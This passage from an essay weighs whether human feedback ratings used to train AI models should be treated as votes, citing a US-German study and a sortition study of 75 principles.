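If women find an answer toxic more often than men do, the share of women among the raters affects what the model learns, whether or not anyone intended it to. The best case for treating judgements as votes is that quotas make the choice of voters visible, and people who lose can at least see that they had an equal say. A binding vote also stops the developer from dismissing a group's judgements as noise when they are inconvenient.

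One argument against this is that most raters spend a minute or two judging an answer, and nobody has asked them to represent anyone. Agreement within groups was low in the US-German study, so one member's judgement is a poor substitute for another's, and Sana and colleagues accept that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". Whoever defines the groups can also change the result, since dividing the same users by age instead of profession may produce a different worst-off group. Voting also gives a mild preference as much weight as a serious need, as in the Pell Grant example, and gives people a reason to misreport their views.

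These objections rule out treating ordinary ratings of single answers as votes, but they are weaker when people knowingly vote on general rules. The 75 principles in the sortition study came from such a process, in which participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Raters could then apply the agreed rules, and a judgement that clearly broke one would be an error. If men and women still differed over what a rule against toxic language covers, the developer could hold another vote on clearer wording.
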